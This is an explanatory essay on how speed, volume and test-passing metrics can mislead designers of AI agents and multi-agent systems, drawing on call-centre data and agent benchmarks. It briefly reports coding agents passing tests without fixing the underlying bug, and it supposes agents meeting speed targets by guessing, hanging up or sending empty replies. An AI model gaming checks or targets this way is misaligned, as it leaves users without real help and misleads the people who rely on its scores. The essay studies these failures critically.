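Alibaba tested an AI support agent on Taobao, its main online shop, in August 2024. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analyse 680,676 chats handled by 647 workers. The company randomly chose 302 of the workers to supervise the agent, which dealt with standard requests, while the other 345 handled every chat themselves. Standard requests made up less than a tenth of all chats. The researchers compared how the two groups changed between the two weeks before the launch and the 17 days after it.

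Chats became shorter on average, and the share of customers who returned with the same issue within seven days hardly changed. But customers gave substantially lower ratings to the chats that the AI agent was eligible to handle. Across the whole dataset, 43% of chats led to another contact within seven days, so the length of a chat often understates how long the problem lasts, whoever handles it.

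The stable return rate suggests that faster service doesn't always make more customers come back. The lower ratings suggest that something still got worse, but they are hard to interpret. Customers rated only 17% of chats, and some may have given the AI agent lower ratings because they would rather have talked to a person. The experiment also compared an AI agent with human workers, so it can't show what would happen if the company rewarded the same agent more strongly for speed.

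It does show how a poor first attempt can make the next stage harder. When software detected that a customer was frustrated and passed the chat to a worker, the worker sent fewer messages and did less to gather information or offer solutions than after a purely technical failure. Workers limited the damage better when they stepped in on their own judgement, before the customer's bad mood had set in. Measuring the AI agent's own chat time would miss all of these effects. It would also miss a benefit of supervising the agent, which was that workers gave more attention to the chats they still handled alone.

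At the IRS, a target for answering calls has drawn workers away from solving cases. For years the agency's main telephone measure was its "Level of Service", roughly the share of eligible callers who get through to an employee. To keep it high during the filing season, the IRS moves staff to the phones. TIGTA (2025), the Treasury office that audits the IRS, found that the rate on one group of lines fell from 92% in January 2024 to 48% in June. Staff can't easily switch between calls and letters, so many sit waiting for the phone to ring. They spent nearly 1.3 million hours waiting in the 2023 filing season. At the 1.21 cases an hour they closed in one type of paperwork, they could have closed more than 1.5 million cases in that time.

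Collins argues that this creates a cycle in which employees wait by the phone, cases stay open, and taxpayers call again to ask about them, so more people are needed to answer calls. Only the idle hours have been measured, not the number of extra calls they cause. Some idle time is also unavoidable if callers are to get through quickly.

The IRS replaced Level of Service in January 2026 and planned a broader measure for October. According to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *The IRS Does Not Accurately Measure the Quality of Telephone Service*, the agency intended to add answered calls and chats to closed paper cases and report the total as the percentage of inquiries resolved. That formula would count every answered call as a resolved inquiry. The Taxpayer Advocate Service replied that the measure must also show whether the taxpayer's issue was solved.

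For TIGTA's *Taxpayers Continue to Experience Customer Service Issues* (2026), auditors listened to recordings of 200 randomly selected IRS calls and found poor service in 52. Eight calls dropped before the issue was resolved, and in five more the employee disconnected the caller. In another nine, the employee promised a transfer that never happened. The auditors counted fourteen callers as receiving inaccurate information, including cases where the employee asked too few questions to understand the problem or sent the caller to the wrong department.

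The auditors did not trace these failures to a speed target, although the failures look like shortcuts such a target would reward, since ending a call early shortens its handling time. IRS managers suggested technical faults, human error and employees deliberately ending calls as possible reasons, but the agency can't reliably tell which applies. Twenty of the 200 calls also had excessive holds, so slowness was nearly as common a problem as calls that ended too soon.

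In CCW Digital's *The Unintended Call Center Consequences of the KPI Average Handle Time*, a former head of customer service at Sony describes a similar mismatch. The call centre's main charts covered handling time, speed of answer and the number of calls, while customers reported that the centre solved fewer than half of their problems the first time. This is one manager's recollection, and it doesn't show that the charts caused the poor results.

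### When the first offer wins

Agents can also face pressure to be fast when nobody has set them a speed target. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, describe a simulated market, built mainly at Microsoft, where buying agents act for customers and selling agents act for restaurants or contractors. A buying agent searches for businesses, asks them questions, receives offers and pays for one. The customer's gain is:

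U = V × F − P

P is the price paid. F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. V is what a suitable purchase is worth to the customer, which the researchers set at twice the average price of the items. If a meal costs $10 on average, V is $20. The customer then gains $11 from a suitable restaurant that charges $9, and $8 from one that charges $12. The customer loses $8 at a restaurant that charges $8 but lacks the outdoor seating they asked for.

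The buying agents were instructed to find a business that met every requirement at the lowest price, so they had good reason to compare offers. Yet the models chose the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time and rarely chose the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time in some conditions. GPT-4.1's choices were the most balanced when it was hiring contractors, but it still chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. The order of businesses in the search results had much less effect on the leading models' choices.

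These rates don't prove that customers were worse off, because the test of search order used three identical businesses, and if offers are identical, an agent may as well take the first. Another experiment in the paper gives some evidence of harm. When buying agents received a hundred search results instead of three, the customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues hypothesize that agents with more results contact more unsuitable businesses and then accept a poor early offer, but the extra information may instead have confused the agents.

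The preference for first offers still changes sellers' incentives. If a restaurant's agent wins far more orders by answering first, its owner has a reason to reward speed and little reason to spend time on a better offer. The same could happen inside a single company's system if an orchestrator sends one question to several agents and accepts the first answer. Speed would then decide which agent's answer is used, even if the agents were instructed only to aim for quality.

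### When speed helps and when it doesn't

Customers who hang up while waiting get no help. Brown et al. (2005), in *Statistical Analysis of a Telephone Call Center*, examined a bank's call records. On ordinary weekdays in November and December, about 16% of regular customers hung up while waiting (5.34 were served for each one who hung up), as did about 38% of potential customers (a ratio of 1.61). A bank that answered more slowly to give better answers could lose many of the people it meant to help.

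A short conversation can also be a sign of good service. Gallup, a polling and consulting company, compared groups of workers in a financial call centre in Latin America. In the groups with the best scores for customer service and first-call resolution, calls were 6.1% shorter than in the rest, and first-call resolution was nearly 13% higher. Skill probably explains both results, because a worker who knows the answer can give it quickly and correctly. Handling time may therefore be a fair guide to quality as long as nobody is under pressure to reduce it. A target makes it a less reliable guide, an effect known as the causal version of Goodhart's law, because a worker or agent without the skill can still keep calls short by guessing or hanging up.

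The effect on the customer therefore depends on how the time is saved. A faster model or a shorter queue can cut the wait without removing any of the work, provided that the capacity isn't taken from unfinished cases, as it was at the IRS. Skipping a question or a check removes part of the work, which may still be worthwhile when the request is clear, an error would do little harm and the customer would notice it at once. Skipping them is riskiest when a request has several plausible meanings and the consequences appear late.

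The earlier formula gives a rough test of whether shorter contacts save the company work. If a 6-minute contact has an 80% chance of success, cutting it to 4 minutes reduces the work per resolved case as long as that chance stays above about 53%. At 60%, the company's work per resolved case drops from 7.5 minutes to 6.7, but the average customer who persists has to get in touch 1.67 times instead of 1.25. A designer who minimises total handling time, repeat contacts included, can therefore still leave customers worse off.

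Several design choices make fast answers less likely to help. If the clock stops at the first reply, an agent can meet its target with an empty one. If each return counts as a new case, a customer who comes back with an unsolved problem adds to the agent's output. Treating silence as success also gives the agent credit for customers who give up. Penalising an agent for handing over to a person encourages it to keep customers it can't help, and the Alibaba results suggest this will make the eventual handover less effective.

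Keeping the case open for longer lets the measure catch some of the failures it would otherwise miss, but the designer has to decide how long to wait. Alibaba checked whether the customer came back within seven days. The Taxpayer Advocate Service describes a stricter IRS measure, "First Touch Resolution", which counts a case as resolved only if the taxpayer makes no other call or office visit for 90 days. A tax problem may well take that long to reappear, but over three months some people will also call about something unrelated, and the measure will count a good answer as a failure. It will also count a taxpayer who gives up after the first call as a success.

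## Why do agents gather information that nobody uses?

Scoring an agent on volume encourages it to keep gathering information after it has found enough. Companies may judge an extraction or search agent by how many fields it fills, how many sources it reads or what share of records it completes. They measure this at the handoff, before anyone has tried to use the material. In the double-charge case, the extraction agent gets the same score whether the writing agent needs two of the thirty-one fields or all of them.

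Adding another field takes the extraction agent almost no work and raises its score. The writing agent then has to process the whole extract, and the company pays for every token (a word or piece of a word) that a model reads or writes. The writing agent normally sends no feedback on which fields helped, so nothing corrects the problem later.

A designer might reasonably think that extra data is at worst a waste of money. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, start from a standard result in decision theory: an additional signal cannot hurt a decision-maker who is free to ignore it. Language models often fail to ignore what they should. *DeepResearch-Slice* (2026) splits a research agent's accuracy into two factors:

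P(correct) = P(retrieved) × P(used | retrieved)

Accuracy is the chance that the search finds enough evidence multiplied by the chance that the model then uses it. A volume score rewards only the first. Suppose that reading three times as many pages raises the first chance from 0.80 to 0.90 but lowers the second from 0.90 to 0.75. Accuracy then falls from 72% to 67.5%, even though the search finds enough evidence more often.

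### Searching after the answer is found

Some of the data that agents gather serves no request. *SHarP* (2026) describes a method for removing unneeded parts of an agent's harness, the software that supplies a model with tools and instructions. One shopping agent put the correct products in its cart, then made 26 more searches and 26 more requests for product details. None of this changed the cart, and the agent stopped only when it reached its step limit. With a smaller harness, it chose equally good products in 14 model calls instead of 43, at 74% lower cost.

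Agents in early versions of Anthropic's research system kept searching when they had sufficient results, looked for sources that did not exist and distracted one another with updates. The lead agent sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple query. Anthropic's engineers watched simulated runs step by step and wrote limits into the instructions. A simple factual question now gets one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls, a comparison gets two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each, and only complex research gets more than ten subagents.

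Neither account mentions a target for how much agents should search, so they evidently search too much even without one. Scoring agents on the number of searches or sources would presumably make the habit harder to remove.

The extra searches can also affect the answer. According to *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), search made models more accurate on questions that had an answer but worse at declining questions that had none. The effect was stronger when the results were noisy, and it could grow progressively over a long conversation.

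Still, volume is often a fair guide to quality. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, Anthropic found that token use explained 80% of the variation in performance. *LifeSearch* (2026), a test of research agents on everyday and work questions, found that longer reports tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.60. But one model averaged 12,089 characters per report and scored 43.1%, while another averaged 9,959 and scored 49.7%. A volume score misleads mainly because it keeps rising after additional volume stops improving quality.

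### The right data in the wrong form

Relevant data may fail to help because of its layout. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had groups of 16 agents send jobs to two simulated servers before a deadline. Server A had failed and recovered, but the status report was two rounds behind and still listed the server's capacity as zero.

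In one test, twelve agents had to choose a server after reading a short note that server A might recover. When the report gave one observation time for both servers, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna chose A 0.7% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 chose it 1.4% of the time. These shares rose to 58.3% and 99.3% with an expanded report that listed the same capacities but, among other additions, gave each server its own observation time and labelled the figures as delayed. In other runs, adding only the separate observation times raised the share choosing A by 91.7 percentage points for Luna and 70.8 for Haiku. The more useful report was also longer, so a rule that shortened every handoff could have removed the observation times that changed the agents' choices.

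In the study's main result, most agents acted on the evidence they shared, although its title suggests that they neglected this evidence too. Ezaki and colleagues gave nine remaining agents a record of a successful request to server A. Server A could take six of their jobs and server B two, so eight could have finished. In four of the five models, nearly every agent acted on the record and chose A, so B sat idle and only about six jobs finished. The fifth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, used both servers but sent too many jobs to the smaller one.

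The agents in those four models did use the information, but all in the same way. They had no way to divide the work, much like the visitors who crowd the bar in the El Farol problem. Giving each agent a different random number, with no instruction on how to use it, raised the average number of completed jobs from 6.00 to 7.25 for GPT-6.1 Sol and from 5.04 to 7.25 for Gemini. It had little or no effect on Luna and Haiku.

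### Evidence that an agent finds and then ignores

*APTInvestBench* (2026) tests agents that investigate prolonged hacking campaigns. It distinguishes evidence an agent never collected from evidence it collected but did not cite in its findings. GPT-6 Astra failed to collect available evidence for 20.0% of the attackers' actions in the test. For another 22.4%, it collected sufficient evidence but did not cite it. A measure of evidence collected would count this second group as successes. The final score would count both groups as failures, although the first calls for better searching and the second for better use of the evidence found.

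In group discussions, early agreement seems to be one reason why agents ignore evidence. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,211 debates in which agents reached a wrong answer. After agreeing too early, agents were 2.8 times as likely to ignore a tool's result later as in debates matched by round and length, though they did so in only 11.6% of cases. Agents also ignored evidence first and then agreed too early.

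Debates could succeed even when agents ignored a result. Errors in handling tools or evidence were about as common in successful debates (39%) as in failed ones (38%). The difference was that agents in the successful debates recovered. Letting agents retrieve documents also helped, cutting the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of multi-step questions.

### Extra material that makes the answer worse

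Researchers test the effect of irrelevant context by asking a model the same questions with and without distractors, meaning added text that does not contain the answer. In *Lost in the Noise* (2026), every model did worse with distractors. The average drop was about 9% for the most robust model and nearly 80% for the least robust. Text that looked relevant usually did the most harm, but random text also had an effect. Giving the models tools improved their results when there were no distractors but made them more vulnerable when there were. The agents relied on the distractors, based new searches on them, and so collected more irrelevant material.

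*The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) looks for the cause inside the model. It tests questions preceded by unrelated statements, such as a sentence about computers performing mathematical simulations. It identifies certain attention heads, components that carry information from earlier text into the model's current step. When these heads drew on the irrelevant sentence, the model's internal support for the correct answer weakened. The model still processed the subject of the question normally, so the irrelevant sentence seems to have competed with the correct answer without erasing the question.

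Training can reduce the harm that irrelevant documents cause. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that such documents lowered its model's factual accuracy by 30–40%, but by only 10% after the model was trained on questions accompanied by irrelevant text. A designer therefore can't assume that a figure measured on one model applies to another.

A message from another agent is a harder distraction to ignore, because it bears on the question and may be wrong. Gong and colleagues tested a common arrangement in which one agent drafts an answer and a second agent, with its own evidence, writes the final one. They ran each task with and without the draft, across five sets of tasks and with five models as the second agent. Of the 2,667 questions the second agent could answer correctly alone, it got 297 (11%) wrong when it saw the draft. In 77 of 82 cases the researchers examined closely,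 it had copied the draft's specific mistake. Telling it to prioritize its own evidence did not help.

### What happens when designers cut messages

If excess messages do harm, removing some should save money and might improve the answers. *Cut the Crap* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) tested this with four agents based on GPT-3.5, now a very old model. Removing 10–30% of the links between agents at random raised accuracy on a broad multiple-choice test by up to 2.83%. The researchers then trained a program to choose which links to cut, and adding it to existing multi-agent systems reduced token use by 28.1–72.8%.

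In a later experiment, however, Li, He and colleagues (2026) found that most random cuts lowered accuracy, as they report in *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*. The results may differ because Zhang and colleagues began with agents that all received one another's messages, whereas Li, He and colleagues began with networks that software had already optimised for the task.

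Choosing the cuts carefully gave better results. Li, He and colleagues tested their method with four ways of building a network and six sets of mathematics, knowledge and programming questions. It reduced total token use by 20.1% to 25.6% and raised average accuracy by 0.44 to 1.09 points. Token use fell in all 24 combinations of network and question set. Accuracy rose in 16, stayed the same in one and fell in seven, by as much as 2.24 points. All the agents used Qwen3-8B, a small model. A larger model might gain less from the cuts if it is better at ignoring distractions.

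Pruning can also remove something an agent needs. *SWE-Pruner Pro* (2026) shortens what a coding agent reads. With one model, it cut input by 13.5%, but the agent solved six fewer of 500 programming tasks. With another model, pruning increased the number of calls.

In Gong and colleagues' tests, removing a correct draft lowered accuracy by 20.7 to 25.4 points, while removing a wrong one raised it by only 10.9 points on database queries. A filter therefore improves accuracy on those queries only if more than about 66% of the drafts it removes are wrong. On one set of multi-step questions, where removing a wrong draft gained just 1.7 points, the threshold was 94%.

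### Facts that agents never pass on

Agents can exchange many messages and still leave out the fact they need to make the right choice. Psychologists study this problem with hidden-profile tasks, which *Consilience* (2026) traces to work by Stasser and Titus in 1985. In these tasks, every member of a group knows some facts that favour a wrong choice, and each also holds a private fact. The group can identify the right choice only by combining the private facts. A 2012 review of such studies found that human groups spent much more time on what everyone already knew than on what only one member knew.

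*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces 65 such tasks for language-model agents. In one, four agents choose whether to send people in an emergency to North Hill, West City or East Town. North Hill, which has a driveway as well as walking trails, is the right choice. However, all four agents know that a mudslide blocks the trails, which makes the other destinations look better. One agent knows that the river is almost level with the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The remaining two agents hold facts about a supply truck and a fire that rule out the tunnel to East Town.

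Across 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, while single agents with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. To find out whether agents failed to share facts or failed to use them, the researchers made every agent disclose everything in its first message. On 18 of the tasks, accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the agents could use the facts once they had them. Adding an agent that only summarised the discussion raised GPT-4.1's accuracy to just 24.1%, because the summary couldn't include facts that no agent had mentioned.

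The tasks were designed to mislead, and nobody told the agents that they held different facts, so these rates don't show how often the problem occurs in ordinary work. The results still complicate the case for cutting messages. Full disclosure worked when each agent had a few short facts, but a real account might have hundreds. Li, Naito and Shirado also tried a rule that limited what agents shared. In two rounds, each agent gave one or two facts relevant to the decision and one reason the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summed up the strongest evidence and voted. This raised GPT-4.1 to 80.0% on the same 18 tasks.

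### Why organisations collect what they don't use

Human organisations also gather more information than they use. Feldman and March (1981), in *Information in organizations as signal and symbol*, observed that people ask for reports and don't read them, and request more information before they have used what they have. Eight to Late's *The unspoken life of information in organisations* (2012) summarises the reasons they give. The people who gather information are usually not the people who use it, and may care more about volume than relevance. Managers expect others to judge their decisions in hindsight, so they try to anticipate every outcome. Organisations also collect data to monitor staff, and rarely need it unless something goes wrong. When rivals use information to win arguments, each side produces more of it and listeners trust it less.

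Feldman and March's best-known point is that gathering information can signal competence. A manager with a thick file appears to have decided rationally, whatever the file contains, and the file reassures people in authority.

The first of these reasons applies to agents almost unchanged, because a handoff by design separates whoever gathers the information from whoever uses it. Fear of blame may apply to the designer. An engineer who expects complaints about missing fields but not about unnecessary ones will probably ask for every field.

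Signalling is a less straightforward explanation because the extraction agent has no career to protect. But if the people or models that grade its work take length as a sign of care, a company that keeps the best-rated version will end up with an agent that collects too much. The correlation between length and score in *LifeSearch* fits this explanation, but it would also appear if longer reports covered more of what the user needed. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher could add true but useless material to some reports and see whether their scores rose.

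### Removing the data to see whether it matters

The most direct test of whether anyone uses a piece of data is to take it away and run the task again. Li, He and colleagues apply this to messages between agents. They block one message, keep the agents, instructions and other messages the same, and calculate:

Δ = Q(with the message) − Q(without it)

Q is the score for the final result. A positive Δ means the message helped, a negative Δ means it did harm, and a Δ of zero means it made no measurable difference to the score. Li, He and colleagues treat negative values as zero because they want to find the messages that support success, but a designer looking for harmful data should keep the negative values.

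A language model's answers vary from run to run, so one comparison proves little. Li, He and colleagues run each version five times to see whether the answers become less consistent without the message. *SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026) removes another source of variation by recording the earlier agents' work once and keeping it fixed, so that only the delivery of the message differs when the last agent decides.

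An average can also hide effects that cancel out. When the second agent in Gong and colleagues' experiments had its own evidence, it was plainly still using the draft, but the draft's average value was close to zero because it corrected about as many answers as it spoiled. A designer should therefore count corrected and spoiled answers separately.

Duplicated facts cause a different error. If the two $40 payments appear in both a payment list and a monthly statement, removing either document alone doesn't change the result, so the test wrongly suggests that neither matters. Testing every combination would solve this, but thirty-one fields have more than two billion combinations. *AgentSoV* (2026) avoids repeated runs by fitting a simplified mathematical model of how changes pass from stage to stage, then using it to calculate each message's effect. The accuracy of the estimate depends on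 the effects being roughly linear.

The presence of a message may matter more than its content. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) separates these two effects for agents that exchange internal numerical states instead of text, and finds that similar overall effects can have different causes. A support company could run a similar check in a test environment by giving the writing agent an extract from another customer's account. If the replies were just as good, the agent would not be using the account details.

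If removing information leaves the result unchanged, that may also point to a fault in the agent that receives it. In *From Evidence to Action* (2026), researchers withheld a record that was decisive for whether an agent should act. Without it, three agents were 37.2 to 45.2 percentage points less likely to act, but they still acted in about half of the runs. The record was needed in all of those runs, so it would be a mistake to delete it from the system because the agents often behaved the same without it.

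### Design choices that produce excess data

An agent whose score rises with every field or page it collects gains nothing by stopping. The request may also be too vague. An extraction agent told to "get the account details" can't tell whether payments or password changes are relevant, but one told to "find out whether we charged this customer twice" can. Anthropic's engineers found that each subagent needed an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits on its task.

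Many systems also pass everything on by default, including descriptions of tools that an agent never uses. In one case in *SHarP*, removing unused parts of the harness cut the input to the first model call from 19,706 tokens to 12,953 and the total cost by 32%, with no change in the number of steps. Agents that search more still need to select what to use. *HiEviDR-Bench* (2026) compared research agents with simpler systems that retrieve documents and answer from them. The agents' advantage came more from keeping distracting evidence out of the report than from finding more relevant evidence.

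The missing feedback from the user of the data is harder to supply. A company could reward the extraction agent only for fields that the writing agent uses, but that is another proxy. The extraction agent would get almost no reward for a fraud warning that matters in one case in two hundred, and it would get a perfect score if the writing agent quoted every field.

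## Why does correct content miss what the user needed?

An accuracy score compares an answer with an existing source, such as a policy document or a reference answer. A grader who knows nothing about the customer charged twice can use the refund policy to confirm that approved refunds reach a card within ten working days, and can use the same document to check thousands of other answers.

The sentence helps a customer whose refund the company approved last week and who wonders where the money is, but not one whose refund nobody has approved. To score usefulness, then, a grader has to know who asked and what they will do next, and may have to wait to see how it turned out. This gives designers a practical reason to score correctness instead.

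The gap between correct content and what the user needed is small when the request states everything that matters. Someone who wants a theorem proved or a column of figures added up usually just needs a correct answer. But most requests at work leave a lot unsaid.

### Relevance and usefulness in search

William Cooper's *A Definition of Relevance for Information Retrieval* (1971) separates logical relevance from utility. A stored sentence is logically relevant to a question if some set of stored sentences implies the answer with it but not without it. It has utility if the searcher is better off for having it, which also depends on what they already know and whether they trust the source. For example, suppose a customer complains about being charged twice. "The plan costs $40 a month" and "two payments of $40 left the account on the third" together imply that one payment was a mistake. Both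 sentences are logically relevant to the complaint, but neither is useful to the customer, who knew both facts before writing.

Researchers usually score search engines on topical relevance. An assessor reads a description of a topic and marks the documents relevant to it, and anyone can reuse those marks to score another engine. In *User Performance versus Precision Measures for Simple Search Tasks*, Turpin and Scholer (2006) tested whether such scores predict how well people search. They gave people search engines whose average precision, which is high when relevant documents come first, ranged from 55% to 95%. Average precision had no significant relationship with the time people took to find one relevant document, and only a weak one with how many they found in five minutes.

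In *When Does Relevance Mean Usefulness and User Satisfaction in Web Search?* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2016), searchers' own ratings of usefulness tracked their satisfaction better than outside assessors' ratings of relevance did. But the assessors could judge usefulness too, once they had more information about the search. If this carries over to agents, a verifier may miss the user's need partly because it was not given the information required to judge that need.

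### How a request loses its purpose

Some of what the user needs is lost before any agent reads the request. In *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* (1968), Robert Taylor described how a library user's question develops from a vague sense that something is missing into a rambling description, and then into a clear statement. Finally, the user rewords it in terms they think the library can handle. Taylor called this last version the compromised need, and it is the only one the librarian hears at first.

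In a multi-agent system, the agents rewrite the request further. Suppose the customer writes, "You took $40 twice and my rent goes out tomorrow." The customer wants the money back today, or at least a warning that it won't arrive in time, but doesn't say so. The orchestrator gives a specialist the task "explain why the account shows two payments and how refunds work". The specialist writes a correct explanation, and a verifier approves it because it satisfies both the task and the refund policy.

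The verifier would have caught a wrong number of days, but it can't detect that the answer ignores the rent, because it received the same paraphrase as the specialist.

Information theory gives this limit an exact form. Let N be the customer's need, R the request, P the orchestrator's paraphrase and A the answer. If each depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it, then:

I(N; A) ≤ I(N; P) ≤ I(N; R)

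The mutual information, I(X; Y), measures how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. The rule, known as the data-processing inequality, means that a specialist who sees only the paraphrase can't recover what the paraphrase dropped, however capable the specialist is. It can still guess. If nineteen in twenty customers who report a double charge want a refund, an agent that assumes so will usually be right without having learned anything about that particular customer. But guessing misses unusual needs, such as the rent.

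Small losses also add up. Suppose a request contains five requirements and is rewritten three times, and each rewrite has a 95% chance of preserving each requirement. The chance that all five survive is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%. These figures are invented, and real losses are probably less even, since a detail mentioned in passing is more likely to be lost than the main point.

The simplest protection is to send the user's own words along with every paraphrase, so that the specialist and the verifier can both read them. This goes against the advice to shorten handoffs, but a customer's message is usually short and adds little length.

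A multi-agent system can miss a requirement even when the user states it explicitly. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from ChatDev, a system in which agents with roles such as chief executive and product officer write software together. Asked for a standard version of Wordle, a game in which players guess a new five-letter word each day, ChatDev wrote a program with a fixed list of words. A more explicit request ruled out a fixed word bank and asked for a random new word every day, but ChatDev produced a fixed list again, along with new errors.

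The first program was a reasonable reading of the request, because the original Wordle also worked through a fixed list of answers. The second program broke an explicit instruction, so the user hadn't left out anything relevant. Cemri and colleagues blame the way the system interprets specifications. A single case can't establish that, and this one doesn't show at which handoff the instruction was lost. The model may also have contributed to the failure, since their ChatDev tests relied mainly on GPT-4o and other models that are now old.

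A change the researchers made to ChatDev's checks is better evidence. Many verifiers in the systems they studied checked only superficial things, such as whether the code compiled. One chess program from ChatDev passed its reviews but was unusable, and nobody had tested it against the rules of chess. When the researchers added a step that checked the result against the high-level aim of the task, ChatDev's success rate rose by 15.6% with the same user requests and model, though many tasks still failed. The improvement suggests that much of the trouble came from what the verifiers checked the work against.

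### Right answers that patients could not use

The largest studies of correct but unhelpful answers involve one model or one agent, so they can't show how much a chain of handoffs adds to the problem. But they do show how much can be lost when a person states the request and when a person receives the answer, and both steps also occur in every team of agents.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) is a study of medical advice. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, each describing a person with symptoms. The 1,298 participants had to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, any source they liked.

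When the models received the scenarios directly, they identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

In the conversations, participants often left out symptoms that the scenario mentioned, in part because they didn't know which ones mattered. The models still named a relevant condition in roughly two thirds of the conversations, about twice as often as participants put one in their final answer. So some correct diagnoses were lost because participants left out symptoms, and more were lost when they had to pick the right suggestion from several.

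The participants were acting out a scenario and weren't ill, and the models date from 2024. Newer models may ask better questions. For designers, the most relevant finding is that neither standard medical exams nor conversations with simulated patients predicted the failures. Models that played the patient got better results than people did, so a company that tests its support agents on simulated customers could miss the same problem. The comparison is also weak evidence that less information is lost when models pass it to one another than when a person is involved, at least if the sender has all the facts and a reason to mention them.

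### Code that passes its tests

Programmers have an unusually good check on correctness because they can write and run tests. They also have a practical standard of usefulness, which is whether a project's maintainers would merge the change, meaning accept it into the project.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares automated test results with maintainers' judgments of AI-written code. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, used SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems from real software projects, where an automated grader marks each solution by running tests. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes and would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests.

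Maintainers don't always agree and sometimes reject good work, so METR also had them review human-written changes and adjusted the agents' results accordingly. If maintainers accepted 70% of the human changes, for example, an agent with 35% accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, roughly half of the agents' test-passing changes still failed review. daily.dev's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, a summary of the study, puts the merge rate 24 percentage points below the automated score on average.

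Some rejections concerned the quality of the code, which the tests were not meant to cover. But The Decoder also reports that many were for basic functional errors, where the agent had passed the tests without fixing the underlying problem. More complete tests would have caught these errors. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that developers often write tests to confirm one particular fix, so the tests may also reject a different solution that works equally well.

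METR had found a wider gap in an earlier and much smaller experiment, *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from large software projects and passed the tests on 38%, but none of its changes was ready to merge. METR estimated that a developer would need another 20 to 30 minutes on average to fix each change that passed, about a third of the time an experienced person would take to do the whole task.

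Unlike human developers, the agents in the 2026 study had no chance to read the comments on a rejected change and try again. METR doesn't regard the result as a basic limit on what the agents can do. The agents also date from mid-2024 to late 2025.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) tests newer models on whether they write changes a maintainer would accept. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. A change that fails any blocking criterion scores zero, and the other criteria contribute to a weighted score. In the October results, Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November.

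Cognition contrasts the tasks in its benchmark, FrontierCode, with one from another benchmark that asks for a faster version of a software library. The instructions for that task specify which features to leave out, how to treat the values 1 and True, and that the result must run at least 5,000 times faster. An agent that follows them carefully will meet the grader's requirements. FrontierCode's instructions are less complete. In one task, the request mentions a bug in one part of the code, but the same bug also exists in a neighbouring part, and one of the grading criteria concerns it. An agent that repairs only the part mentioned has followed the request but left the user with the bug.

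The new version separates models that looked similar on the old one. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% on FrontierCode 1.1 to 45.5% on the new version, while Kimi K3 fell from 44.2% to 17.7%. This could mean that weaker models are worse at inferring what a user left out, but the new tasks also require changes to 67% more files on average, so their size may explain part of the drop. Cognition has an interest in the subject because it sells a coding agent. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an entry in an independent review of benchmarks, marks the earlier version "Not enough info".

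Human maintainers miss things too. In 80% of FrontierCode 2.0's tasks, the reference solution differs from the one the project accepted, partly because closer review found subtle faults in the accepted one. A maintainer's approval is therefore an imperfect proxy for usefulness, though a better one than a set of tests.

In all these tests, one agent received the whole request and could search the whole project. Dividing the work could make the neighbouring bug harder to find. If an orchestrator gives each coding agent one file, the agent that repairs the bug never sees the second copy, and the agent with the second copy doesn't know there is a bug. Both could still pass every test of their own part.

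### Work graded by the people who would use it

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, graded models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models in November. Graders marked the results by hand against the standard Epoch expects of an employee. No model met that standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

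GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. The 17-point gap suggests that the two kinds of test measure different things. The newsletter writer Zvi sees the same contrast in use, and argues in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted.

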